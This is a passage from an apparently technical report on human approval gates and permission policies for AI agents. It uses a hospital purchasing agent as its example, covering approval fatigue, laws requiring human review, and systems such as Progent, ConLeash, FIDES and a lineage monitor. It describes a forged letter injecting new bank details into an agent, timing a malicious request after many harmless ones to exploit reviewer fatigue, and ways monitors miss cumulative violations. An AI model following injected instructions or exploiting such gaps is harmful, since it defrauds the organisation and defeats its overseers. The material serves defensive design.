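Without a gate, the expected loss on the $40,000 payment is $200. Asking reduces it by $27.20, to $172.80. The formula leads to asking because it compares asking only with letting the agent act alone, which is even worse.

Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, can be better than asking first. If the agent asks, the average benefit is about $49, but the remaining loss and the cost of the question leave the hospital $125 worse off. The hospital would do better to have a clerk make the payment by hand, unless her mistakes would cost more than $125 per payment.

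The gate therefore needs a second test, a ceiling on the loss that remains after asking:

**p × (1 − q) × H ≤ the ceiling.**

If the hospital sets the ceiling at $20 per action, the payment fails by a wide margin. It would fail even if only one such payment in 1,000 were harmful, because the remaining $34.56 would still exceed the ceiling. So the hospital doesn't need an exact value for p, which it may have seen too few frauds to estimate.

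An action that fails the second test needs either a ban or a stricter gate than ordinary approval. To cut the remaining loss on this payment to $20, the gate would have to catch 90 percent of harmful payments. Suppose that calling the supplier on a number the hospital already has raises the catch rate to 95 percent and costs $15 in staff time. The remaining loss falls to $10, and the hospital gains about $24 on average by letting the agent handle the payment. If no affordable check comes close to 90 percent, the hospital should not let the agent make such payments.

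With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, ordinary approval is the right choice only for payments between about $2,900 and $4,600. Asking for approval of smaller payments costs more than the losses it prevents, while larger payments still carry too much loss even with approval. If the finance officer caught 60 percent of harmful payments, the range would run from about $670 to $10,000.

Requiring more effort from the approver helps only if the approver then catches a larger share of bad actions. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of AWS's design guidelines, recommends a simple approve-or-reject choice for a single consequential action and an additional typed confirmation for an irreversible one. Typing takes more effort, but a finance officer who types the confirmation without checking the account number is no more likely to catch a forgery.

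Without approval, the $20 refund has an expected loss of ten cents, so it passes the second test. A thousand such refunds a day would have an expected loss of $100, so the hospital also needs a ceiling for the daily total. Some losses, such as a patient's death, shouldn't be given a dollar value, so for medication orders the hospital can cap the probability of serious harm instead.

### What each extra request costs

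Approval fatigue lowers the catch rate, which we have so far treated as fixed. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more approval prompts.

Suppose the finance officer receives ten requests a day for payments of $40,000, with a combined expected loss of $2,000. If she reads them first thing in the morning and catches 17 percent of the harmful ones, she averts $340 of that loss. If she has to answer 50 questions about refunds first and her catch rate falls to 5 percent, she averts only $100. The refund questions then cost the hospital $240 in lost protection, or $4.80 each, almost five times the $1 it pays for the minute she spends on each one.

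Turan explored this effect in a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. When that number was 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through if the guard asked about every action. Asking about 64 percent of actions, the best rate in the simulation, reduced this to 42 percent. Turan assumed the decline instead of measuring it, so the simulation can't show how many requests a real person can handle. Anthropic's figures support a decline, but they also suggest that a fresh reviewer is far less reliable than Turan assumed.

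An attacker can exploit the decline. In the simulation, the guard required approval for 88 percent of routine actions, and an attacker who submitted one malicious action after 50 harmless ones got it approved 40 percent of the time. A forger could similarly send the hospital dozens of trivial account queries before the letter with the new bank details.

If the hospital's finance officer can carefully read only ten requests a day, she should get the ten where her judgment would prevent the most loss, plus any that the law requires a person to decide. Fixed rules should handle everything else by allowing it, forbidding it or sending it to a stricter gate.

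## Where law and practice already require human approval

The hospital can decide whether its finance officer reviews a $3,000 payment. But the law already requires a person to approve some other decisions, and the hospital can't remove that approval step because the reviewer is slow or catches too few problems.

Legal requirements differ most in when the person has to act. Suppose an insurer's software labels a patient's hip operation unnecessary, though her surgeon ordered it. If the law requires prior approval, the insurer can't refuse the operation until a doctor has made that decision. If the law requires only later review, the insurer can refuse at once, and the patient may then ask for a person to reconsider. Later review costs the insurer less, because many patients never ask for it. But a patient who is wrongly refused has to notice the mistake, object and go without the operation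 while she waits. Some laws require only that someone supervise the software and be able to stop it.

### Two keys and two clerks

The US military has long applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or with the controls that launch it, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles, the crew traditionally kept the launch keys in a safe with two locks, and each officer could open only one. The key switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.

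Only the president can order a launch. The officers check that the order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. The rule therefore protects against an officer who acts without an order, but not against a bad order from the president.

Banks use a similar control called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transfer. Another, the checker, compares it with the invoice or the customer's instruction and releases it. The software blocks one account from doing both. The collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995 shows why this separation matters. Its trader Nick Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, which let him hide losses of more than £800 million.

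Separate people can still make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent nearly $900 million. According to a federal court's 2021 ruling, the three people who handled the payment in turn all believed the settings would keep the loan principal inside the bank. The second and third looked at the same confusing screen as the first, so they had no independent way to find the error.

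When the hospital's agent pays a supplier, the agent is the maker and the finance officer is the checker. The agent must not hold her login, because it could then approve its own payments. The separation also fails if the finance officer tells the agent to make a payment and then approves it herself. The log would list both the agent and the officer, but only one person would have considered the payment. Under maker-checker, the hospital would have to record who gave the agent the task and send the approval request to someone else.

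### Biometric matches under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, contains its own two-person rule. The article covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.

Most of Article 14 requires human supervision of high-risk systems but does not require anyone to approve each output before the system or its user acts on it. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

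Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, which is recognizing people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions. Under the legal text, the organization may not act or make a decision based on a match until two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A stadium would need both confirmations before turning away a banned fan because a camera recognized him. The rule does not cover a fingerprint reader that only checks whether an employee is who she claims to be.

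Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator, so they can be less independent than the officers in a launch center. The recital also suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields someone can lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country because of a false match, so the exception removes the second person from some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

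None of this applies yet, because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, instead of August 2, 2026. The new date covers remote biometric identification. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.

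### Decisions about borrowers, patients and workers

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The article normally requires a person to take part before the decision takes effect. An organization may skip this human involvement if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the affected individual explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the individual obtain human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the result. Decisions that use health data also need the individual's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial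 public interest.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for banks to use in deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions in connection with contracts easier to justify, so anyone relying on the article should check its current wording.

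California's SB 1120, a 2024 law in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. This is prior approval, since a refusal is not valid without the clinician's decision.

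The prohibition on software covers denials, delays and changes, but not approvals. A payment gate does the reverse, since it requires a person to approve a payment but lets software refuse one. Both require a person to make the decision where a mistake would do the most harm. A wrong payment loses the hospital's money, and a wrong refusal by an insurer leaves a patient untreated.

The California Legislature passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on August 31, 2026. The governor's deadline for signing or vetoing bills is September 30, and signed bills normally take effect on January 1, 2027, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the bill would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline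 or fire workers. Employers that rely primarily on such a system would also have to provide human review, notify the worker and give the worker access to data.

SB 947 focuses on firing and discipline, where the harm to a worker is most obvious. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to requiring businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" to give notice.

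The US Department of Homeland Security has a similar internal rule, which forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* (2026), a 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions. The officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy.

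### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is looser than requiring a person to approve every attack, which people often assume is the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the phrase means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include manual control over each shot.

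The directive requires prior approval of the weapon but not of its individual targets. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the military fields it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. A commander then decides where to use it, and the weapon can select targets by itself. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

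In software-agent terms, this is a standing rule with a built-in "ask" for unforeseen situations. If the military changes the algorithms, missions, environments or targets so much that the earlier review no longer covers them, the weapon needs both approvals again. The hospital could likewise review its standing rules whenever it replaces the model behind its agent.

The senior review isn't required for weapons whose targets an operator chooses, or for operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming objects in attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The directive also doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so limits on an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network would have to come from another policy.

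Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The wording may soon change, because President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June. In mid-August, the official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, published by the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), still listed the January 2023 version. A Senate committee has also put the human-judgment requirement into its draft of the 2027 defense bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. If Congress enacts the requirement, the department could no longer drop it by rewriting the directive.

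The Pentagon has stricter human-approval rules for some computer code than for individual targets. Since September 8, 2026, a person has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Developers remain accountable for the code and must treat AI output as unverified. The rules differ partly because a code change can usually wait for a reviewer, unlike the response to an incoming missile.

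The most prominent international commitment on AI and nuclear weapons came on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is one sentence in the governments' accounts of the meeting, not a treaty. It doesn't define human control or provide for inspections. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the systems that inform it, so a leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning of an attack would still satisfy it.

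### When the required person is a rubber stamp

The obvious objection to all these rules is that the person may approve whatever the software proposes. The institution can then say that a human decided, and the human gets the blame if the decision was wrong. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Those doctors had the competence and the authority to decide differently. (How well people judge approval requests in experiments is the subject of a later section.)

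The texts address this objection in different ways. SB 1120 has the strictest competence requirement, a license and knowledge of the clinical issue at hand. The AI Act requires competence and training but no specific qualification. It also requires designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that an overseer needs enough AI literacy, training and authority to understand when something may be wrong. Directive 3000.09 refers to trained operators and requires weapons to show them clearly what the system is doing and how to switch off its functions.

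Human approval is only a safeguard if the reviewer has the authority to refuse. The AI Act explicitly requires that authority. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, but European data protection regulators addressed it in their 2018 guidance on automated decisions. They said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

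These rules are weakest on review time, since neither the EU texts, SB 1120 nor the directive sets a minimum for a decision. California does give insurers a deadline for deciding on requests for care, which protects patients from waiting but also puts pressure on the reviewing doctor. SB 1120 limits speed indirectly by listing what the clinician has to consider. Nobody can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a log with such times would be evidence that the insurer broke the law.

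SB 947 goes further by requiring corroboration. If the software did most of the evaluating, a person would have to check the result and find evidence to support it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill for the California Legislature listed possible sources of evidence, including managers' evaluations, the worker's output and witness interviews. The employer could not use the software's result to fire or discipline anyone if the reviewer couldn't corroborate it or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

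Requiring a reviewer to name evidence from outside the software is more promising than asking for a second click, because she has to look for that evidence and an auditor can check whether she did. Under the AI Act's recital, two log entries could be enough to document the two verifications of a face, even if both people only glanced at the match. But finding outside evidence takes work, and an employer could try to avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one factor among several.

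### Which hospital actions these rules touch

The laws above don't affect most of the purchasing agent's work, including the actions most likely to lose money. None of them requires a person to approve an invoice or a change of bank details, although EU rules for electronic payments tie a payer's approval to one amount and one payee. The table shows where a rule or practice would matter, depending on the hospital's location.

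| Action | Rule or practice | What it means for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice or change a supplier's bank details | Maker-checker | Someone other than the person who gave the agent the task should approve |
| Ask a California insurer to cover a hip implant | SB 1120 | The agent may send the request, but a clinician at the insurer must make any refusal |
| Discipline a California clerk because of errors in the agent's log | SB 947, if in force | A manager must not rely on the log alone, and must corroborate it if it is the main evidence |
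| Change a patient's medication in the EU | GDPR Article 22 and possibly AI Act Article 14 | A doctor should decide before the order changes |

The table does not include sending a patient's scan to an implant maker because disclosing data is not in itself a decision about the patient. Other privacy law and the patient's permission govern that disclosure.

The medication order is the hardest case. If the agent replaced one blood thinner with another on its own, the decision would probably affect the patient significantly enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it would use her health data. In the example, the agent only proposes the change and a doctor accepts it. But after the SCHUFA ruling, the hospital shouldn't assume that the doctor's approval takes the decision outside Article 22 if she nearly always accepts what the agent proposes. If the software counts as a medical device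 that needs outside assessment, the oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act will apply from August 2028.

To prepare for both rules, the hospital can show the doctor the patient's kidney function, the patient's other drugs and the reason for the shortage next to the proposed substitute. It can also make refusing the change as easy as accepting it. The hospital has to give the doctor enough time to read this information, because neither law specifies how much.

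## Writing and enforcing rules that depend on context

Once the hospital has decided who can permit each action and which actions are serious enough to ask about, somebody has to write those decisions as rules that a program can check. A records officer told to "send the implant maker what it needs" knows which maker, patient and details are meant, but a program has to get all three from the rule or look them up.

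### What a rule has to specify

If an agent tries to send a patient's hip measurements to an implant maker, whether to allow it depends on eight facts, and a change in any one of them could change the answer.

| Fact | In this case | A change that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The purchasing agent | A second agent that it started |
| Person served | The purchasing clerk | Someone with no role in ordering |
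| Tool | The secure supplier portal | Ordinary email |
| Arguments | One patient, one maker | Fifty patients |
| Resource | Two measurements from a record | The whole record |
| Purpose | Ordering her implant | The maker's marketing |
| Setting | She has agreed and has an operation date | She has cancelled the operation |
| History | The agent has opened only her record | It has just read a letter from a stranger |

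The gate can read the tool and its arguments from the call, and it can look up most of the other context a rule depends on. Purpose is the hardest part to check because a program can't observe why somebody wants something. It can only check a substitute, such as whether the hospital has an open implant order for this patient. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because a forged letter can influence what the agent writes.

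### Describing a context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a way to write down the context of a disclosure. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable only if all five of its parts fit the norms of the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists these parts as the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes on.

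*Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives the example of a patient who tells her doctor about her health on the condition of confidentiality. If she tells a friend instead, the condition might be reciprocity, since friends expect to hear about each other's problems. The doctor and the friend may therefore do different things with the same information. For the hip measurements, the condition might be that the maker uses them only for this patient's implant and that her consent still stands.

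Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed parts of the theory in formal logic. Their norms can refer to past and future actions as well as to the people and data involved. A positive norm describes a flow that is allowed, and a negative norm one that is not. According to Barth and colleagues, the model can express many of the privacy rules in US law, including those in the health privacy law HIPAA. The hospital's rule for the measurements could look like this in a logic with a "since" operator:

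**send(measurements, maker) → (no withdrawal) since (patient consented)**

The agent may send the measurements only if the patient consented earlier and has not since withdrawn consent. The gate can check this from a dated list of consents. Nobody can check a norm about the future, such as "the maker must delete the data within 90 days", when the agent sends the data, so the hospital has to follow it up later.

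Contextual integrity covers only information, so it doesn't help a gate decide whether to pay a $12,400 invoice. It also assumes that someone can tell which context applies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act in many contexts at once and that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance. For example, a supplier's sales representative who is also a patient might ask about a delivery and his own test results in one email. Researchers disagree about whether the theory needs revision or only a new way of applying it.

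### Fixed choices and plain language

The easiest rules to write are fixed choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". They are easy to understand, but they usually apply to a whole tool. If a clerk selects "Always" when the agent first searches price lists, the same permission may later let it search patient records.

A rule in plain language can be more precise without being harder to write. Six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey let users write rules this way. A model can then translate each rule into a formal one that ordinary software enforces. ConLeash, a system Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present in *Options, Not Clicks*, does this. It asks a model for the formal rule and, in a separate request, for test cases, such as a call that the rule should block. If the rule fails a test, the model tries again.

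In the ConLeash user study, 16 people wrote 48 such rules, and the system correctly translated and enforced 45. The other three were too vague, for example "don't touch my photos". The tests can miss a misunderstanding, because the model could misread the rule the same way in both requests. If it takes "touch" to mean "delete", the rule will pass its tests and still let the agent email the photos to a stranger. The hospital should therefore show the author of each rule a few calls that it would allow and a few that it would block.

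### Rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses symbolic rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A model drafts the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more, but ordinary software decides how to handle each proposed change.

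Suppose the clerk asks the hospital's agent to pay the invoices due on Tuesday. With Progent, the task could go as follows:

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for invoices due on Tuesday and to look up the orders they belong to.
2. The search returns the $12,400 glove invoice. The model proposes a rule that allows a payment to the glove supplier.
3. The new rule would let the agent do something it couldn't do before, so it needs approval. The finance officer approves it.
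4. The agent looks up the order, which confirms the amount. The model proposes limiting the payment to exactly $12,400. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval.
5. A letter attached to the invoice gives a new account number. The model is fooled and proposes a rule that allows a change of bank details. This again adds a permission, and the finance officer can refuse it.

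To tell the two kinds of change apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If none exists, the change is a narrowing:

**calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy**

An update that drops one permission and adds another has to count as an expansion too, or an attacker could swap a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

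Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which planted text is meant to misdirect the agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. Only 6 percent of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a human approver would have had few requests to review. Progent can also be set to approve every expansion automatically, but then the solver's distinction between expansions and other updates provides no protection.

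Narrowing a policy can still do harm. Suppose the initial policy allows the agent to pay the glove supplier into any account. If the forged letter leads the model to limit payments to the forger's account, the solver will classify the change as a narrowing and apply it. The agent gains no new permissions, but it can now pay only into the forger's account. The initial policy must therefore limit payments to the account on the supplier register.

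*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two more general limits of Progent. Its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write. It also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks that alter the agent's text responses. For instance, the agent could give the finance officer a false account number, which she might then enter herself.

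### Reusing an approval within bounds

ConLeash asks the user about a call and then reuses the answer for calls that are no riskier. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. It ranks the possible values of each. For sources, one file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole disk. For destinations, the internal network is narrower than the internet. For effects, reading is narrower than reading and writing.

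These orders together form what mathematicians call a lattice. An earlier approval covers a new call only if the call is within it on all four counts:

**source ≤ approved source, destination ≤ approved destination, sensitivity ≤ approved sensitivity, and effects ⊆ approved effects**

Suppose the clerk lets the hospital's agent read one price list and chooses the option "any file in this folder". Her approval now covers ordinary data the agent reads from that folder into its working memory. She has already set a rule that sensitive data must never go to the internet.

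| Next call | Comparison with her approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list | Within it on all four counts | Allow |
| Delete an old price list | Deleting goes beyond reading | Ask |
| Open a patient's record | Wrong folder, and sensitive | Ask |
| Email a summary of the record to a supplier | Breaks the rule she set in advance | Deny |

ConLeash can deny the last call because it carries the "sensitive" label forward. If the agent reads a patient's record and writes a summary, the summary is labeled sensitive too. When the agent runs a program whose effects ConLeash can't predict, ConLeash labels the output sensitive to be safe.

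When several earlier decisions cover the same call, ConLeash applies the narrowest one, so a user can let the agent read a folder except for one file. If the decisions conflict and none is narrower, ConLeash asks the user. This procedure doesn't apply to rules the user set in advance, which no later approval can override.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 simulated sessions, which a model generated and the researchers reviewed. It allowed 98.3 percent of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4 percent of calls that went beyond an earlier approval. In 50 recorded sessions from six software developers, it caught 278 of 291 such calls, while a system that grants permission for a whole tool caught none. That comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls were violations.

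In the user study, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. The ConLeash permissions had limits, and the software prompted users again when the agent exceeded them, so they are less of a concern than lasting permissions normally are.

A model still assigns the four descriptions to each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the comparison itself. If the model labels a patient's record as ordinary data, the comparison applies the rules correctly but to the wrong label. The hospital would also need rules that set time limits, such as "allow for today", and rules that distinguish a colleague's email address from an outsider's, but the rule language can't express either.

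### Permission graphs and data labels

Some rules depend on the order of events. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2027) examined instructions that programmers wrote for coding agents in public software projects. It found rules about order, such as "do not commit before running tests", in 90 percent of the projects and nested conditions in more than 40 percent.

Their system, FAVA, represents a task as a graph. The points are data sources, tool calls and destinations, and the lines show which depends on which. A model extracts the facts and rules from text, and a solver then checks whether the next action would break a rule. For the hospital, a rule about order could read:

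**pay(invoice) → the warehouse has already confirmed delivery**

In tests on 801 cases, FAVA blocked 98.9 percent of forbidden actions but allowed only 57.7 percent of acceptable ones. It allowed all 91 acceptable actions in two of the test sets, but only 3 of 72 in the other two, where it had to interpret indirect or ambiguous instructions. FAVA blocks whatever remains unclear instead of asking anyone, so a hospital that used it this way would soon fail to pay some of its suppliers.

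Labels on data take a different approach. In FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, every piece of data has a label for who may read it and a label for whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result. If purchasing and the pharmacy may read a patient's drug list, and purchasing and the supplier may read an order, only purchasing may read a document made from both:

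**{purchasing, pharmacy} ∩ {purchasing, supplier} = {purchasing}**

The trust label defends against prompt injection. Once the agent has read a letter from an untrusted sender, FIDES treats everything that follows as potentially influenced by it and blocks consequential actions. This would stop the forged letter from changing the glove supplier's account, but it could also stop the agent from paying unrelated invoices for the rest of the task. FIDES reduces this unnecessary blocking by storing untrusted text where the main model can't see it. A second model without tools can read the text and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date or "yes" or "no".

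With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same rules, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used o1. Someone still has to label the sources correctly. If the hospital marks all letters from registered suppliers as trusted, the forger only has to break into one supplier's email.

Systems that label data also need a way to remove the labels. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should be able to redact or summarize a document for someone who isn't allowed to see all of it. The hospital's agent could then send an implant maker a list of sizes without names. FAVA would allow this only if a trusted redaction program had removed the names, because a model's claim that its summary is harmless doesn't prove that it is. This restriction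 is sensible for patient data, since a size and an operation date may be enough to identify someone in a small town.

### Why no system has all three advantages

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 systems they surveyed. Twelve kept the user's effort low, eleven expressed their rules in a formal language with exact meanings, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically, so that the same rule and call always lead to the same answer. None of the 21 fully combined all three. Of the low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two others had formal rules.

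Michael and Roesner consider the combination achievable because systems with two of the qualities already exist. The obstacle may be translating what people mean into rules that software can check. This takes effort if users do it themselves, and if a model does it, mistakes can enter before the deterministic part begins, as they do in ConLeash and FAVA. A hospital is in a better position than a private user because it can pay someone to write and check a formal rule once, then apply it to thousands of payments.

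The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested mostly relied on frequent prompts or on an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. They were better than most of the research systems at letting users change permissions later. None of the 21 research systems had a proof that its enforcement software worked correctly, and six didn't state what kind of attack they were meant to withstand.

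### A policy for the hospital

The hospital can write its policy in two parts. The first lists everything the agent may do:

1. Read stock levels, the operating schedule and the records of patients on that schedule.
2. Pay a supplier on the register, into the registered account, for an open order of up to $100,000.
3. Change the bank details of a supplier on the register.
4. Write to a supplier on the register.
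5. Propose a substitute drug to the prescribing doctor.

The gate denies anything that isn't on this list. The second part sets a minimum gate for some of the listed actions.

| If the agent wants to | The gate must at least |
|---|---|
| Make a payment above $10,000, or one that takes the account's thirty-day total above $10,000 | Ask the finance officer |
| Pay a supplier whose bank details changed in the past week | Ask the finance officer |
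| Make a payment above $40,000 | Apply a stricter gate |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Apply a stricter gate |
| Send a supplier anything derived from a patient's record | Ask the records officer |
| Send it without that patient's current consent | Deny |
| Open more than 50 patient records in a day | Deny |

The amounts are provisional until the hospital measures how many bad payments its finance officer catches. The next section explains what a stricter gate requires.

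When several rules match, the strictest one applies. From least to most strict, the outcomes are allow, ask, stricter gate, and deny. If two rules require approval from different people, both people must approve. XACML, a 2003 standard language for access rules, lets organizations choose among several ways to resolve such conflicts. Yan's software also applies the strictest matching rule, and it asks the user if no rule matches or a tool's label is uncertain. The hospital denies by default, which is safer for an agent with a narrow job but would frustrate someone whose assistant does something new every day.

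A $3,000 glove invoice that arrives three days after a change of bank details now goes to the finance officer. If the details had not changed, the agent would have paid it without asking, provided the thirty-day total stayed low enough. A $60,000 payment to the same supplier matches three rules and gets the stricter gate. A payment to an unknown company matches no permission, so the gate denies it.

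The two parts also ensure that a riskier setting never gets a weaker gate. Every permission in the first part has an upper limit, and every rule in the second part takes effect once a risk is high enough. As a payment grows, it can lose its permission or trigger more rules, but the rules that already applied still apply. The same holds for the number of records opened and the sensitivity of a message.

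This prevents some tempting exceptions. For example, an administrator might want to let the agent make large payments at night without asking because the finance officer is asleep, which would remove the check when a fraud would go unnoticed for longest. However, an urgent payment at 3 a.m. has to wait unless the hospital names someone who can approve it at night.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

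To apply the rule on patient data, the gate has to determine whether a file was "derived from a patient's record", which the tool call doesn't show. Suppose the agent opens three records, copies the patients' names and operation dates into a file called delivery_dates.csv and asks to send it to a supplier. The tool, the recipient and the file name give no sign that the file contains patient data.

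This is a cumulative violation, as is splitting a $40,000 payment into five, because each step looks permitted but the result is forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, which a gate can detect from the proposed call and its arguments alone. The running totals in the hospital's policy catch cumulative violations that involve amounts, but catching the hidden patient data requires a record of where each file came from, known as its lineage.

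Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this record from the calls the agent actually makes, without relying on the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor assumes that everything the agent used for it may be inside. In symbols, the lineage L of a new file z made from the inputs x₁ to xₖ includes the lineage of every input:

**L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ)**

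The monitor compares the lineage with the user's rules before each consequential action and returns one of three verdicts:

- "Unknown" means that the record is too incomplete to judge the action.
- "Violation" means that the record is complete and the action would break a rule.
- "Allowed" means that the record is complete and the monitor found no breach.

A system with only two verdicts would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or a violation. In the hospital, the gate might return "unknown" if someone edited the delivery file on a laptop that the monitor can't see. It could then ask the records officer to check the file and tell her which part of the file's history is missing.

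In a test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2 percent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 acceptable actions. It detected a smaller share of cumulative violations (69 of 80) than of local ones (38 of 40). The 120 cases were variants of only 24 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent attacks would.

Hossain and colleagues then used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. With an agent based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of attacks that caused an unauthorized effect fell from 43.3 percent to 5.0 percent. The number of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. A second small model had similar results. (The paper also tested approval screens on people, which a later section covers.)

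The results depended heavily on how complete the record was. Without the links between files, the monitor caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier steps, it caught 16. When it could see only part of the agent's activity, it caught 51, and the agent completed only 76.7 percent of its legitimate tasks because the gate blocked unknowns. A hospital whose old software keeps poor logs should expect results closer to these.

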